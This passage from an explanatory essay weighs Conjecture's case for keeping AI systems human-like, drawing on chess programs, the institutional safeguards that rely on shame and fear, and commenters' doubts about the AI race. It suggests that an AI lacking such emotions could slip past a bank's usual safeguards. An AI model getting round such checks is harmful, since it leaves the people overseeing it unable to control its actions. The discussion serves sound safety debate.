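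The chess programs support part of this argument. Two programs of equal strength can fail in very different ways, and the human-like one is easier to understand. When a player makes a blunder such as losing a queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. One opponent told Zhang, Jacob and colleagues that Allie made reasonable human mistakes, while a standard program set to play weakly made absurd ones.

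But how familiar a system is depends on more than its abilities. Conjecture acknowledges that institutions also rely on people's emotional and cultural limits and their wish to protect themselves, but it expects to leave most emotions, values and desires out of its systems. A bank can usually trust a cashier partly because the cashier would be ashamed to steal and afraid of prison. A system with the same abilities but no shame or fear would be less familiar than people might expect from its test scores, and the bank's usual safeguards might not work on it.

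Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, disputed a more basic assumption in a comment on Conjecture's post. Conjecture had written that people have a lot of experience building "broadly beneficial and safe" systems at the human level. Wei Dai replied that people don't know how to do this, and that this is a major reason for the present danger. People can't reliably design a corporation or an economy whose most powerful leaders won't race to build risky AI, and even organisations devoted to AI safety have joined the race. Conjecture also gave this race as its reason for secrecy.

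Another commenter answered that institutions have at least improved. Food companies no longer routinely and knowingly put poison in food, as they did in Victorian times, and medicine now does more good than harm. A reply pointed out that some food companies have added sesame, an allergen, to products so that they can't be blamed for failing to keep it out.

Food and medicine became safer over more than a century, as people survived many failures and changed the rules in response. Regulators would have much less time to learn from systems that can finish a ten-year project in eight days. Conjecture's argument is strongest as a comparison, since institutions that struggle to control people would probably do worse with a completely unfamiliar kind of mind. But the companies racing to build AI are made up of people, so keeping a system within the human range would not by itself make it safe.
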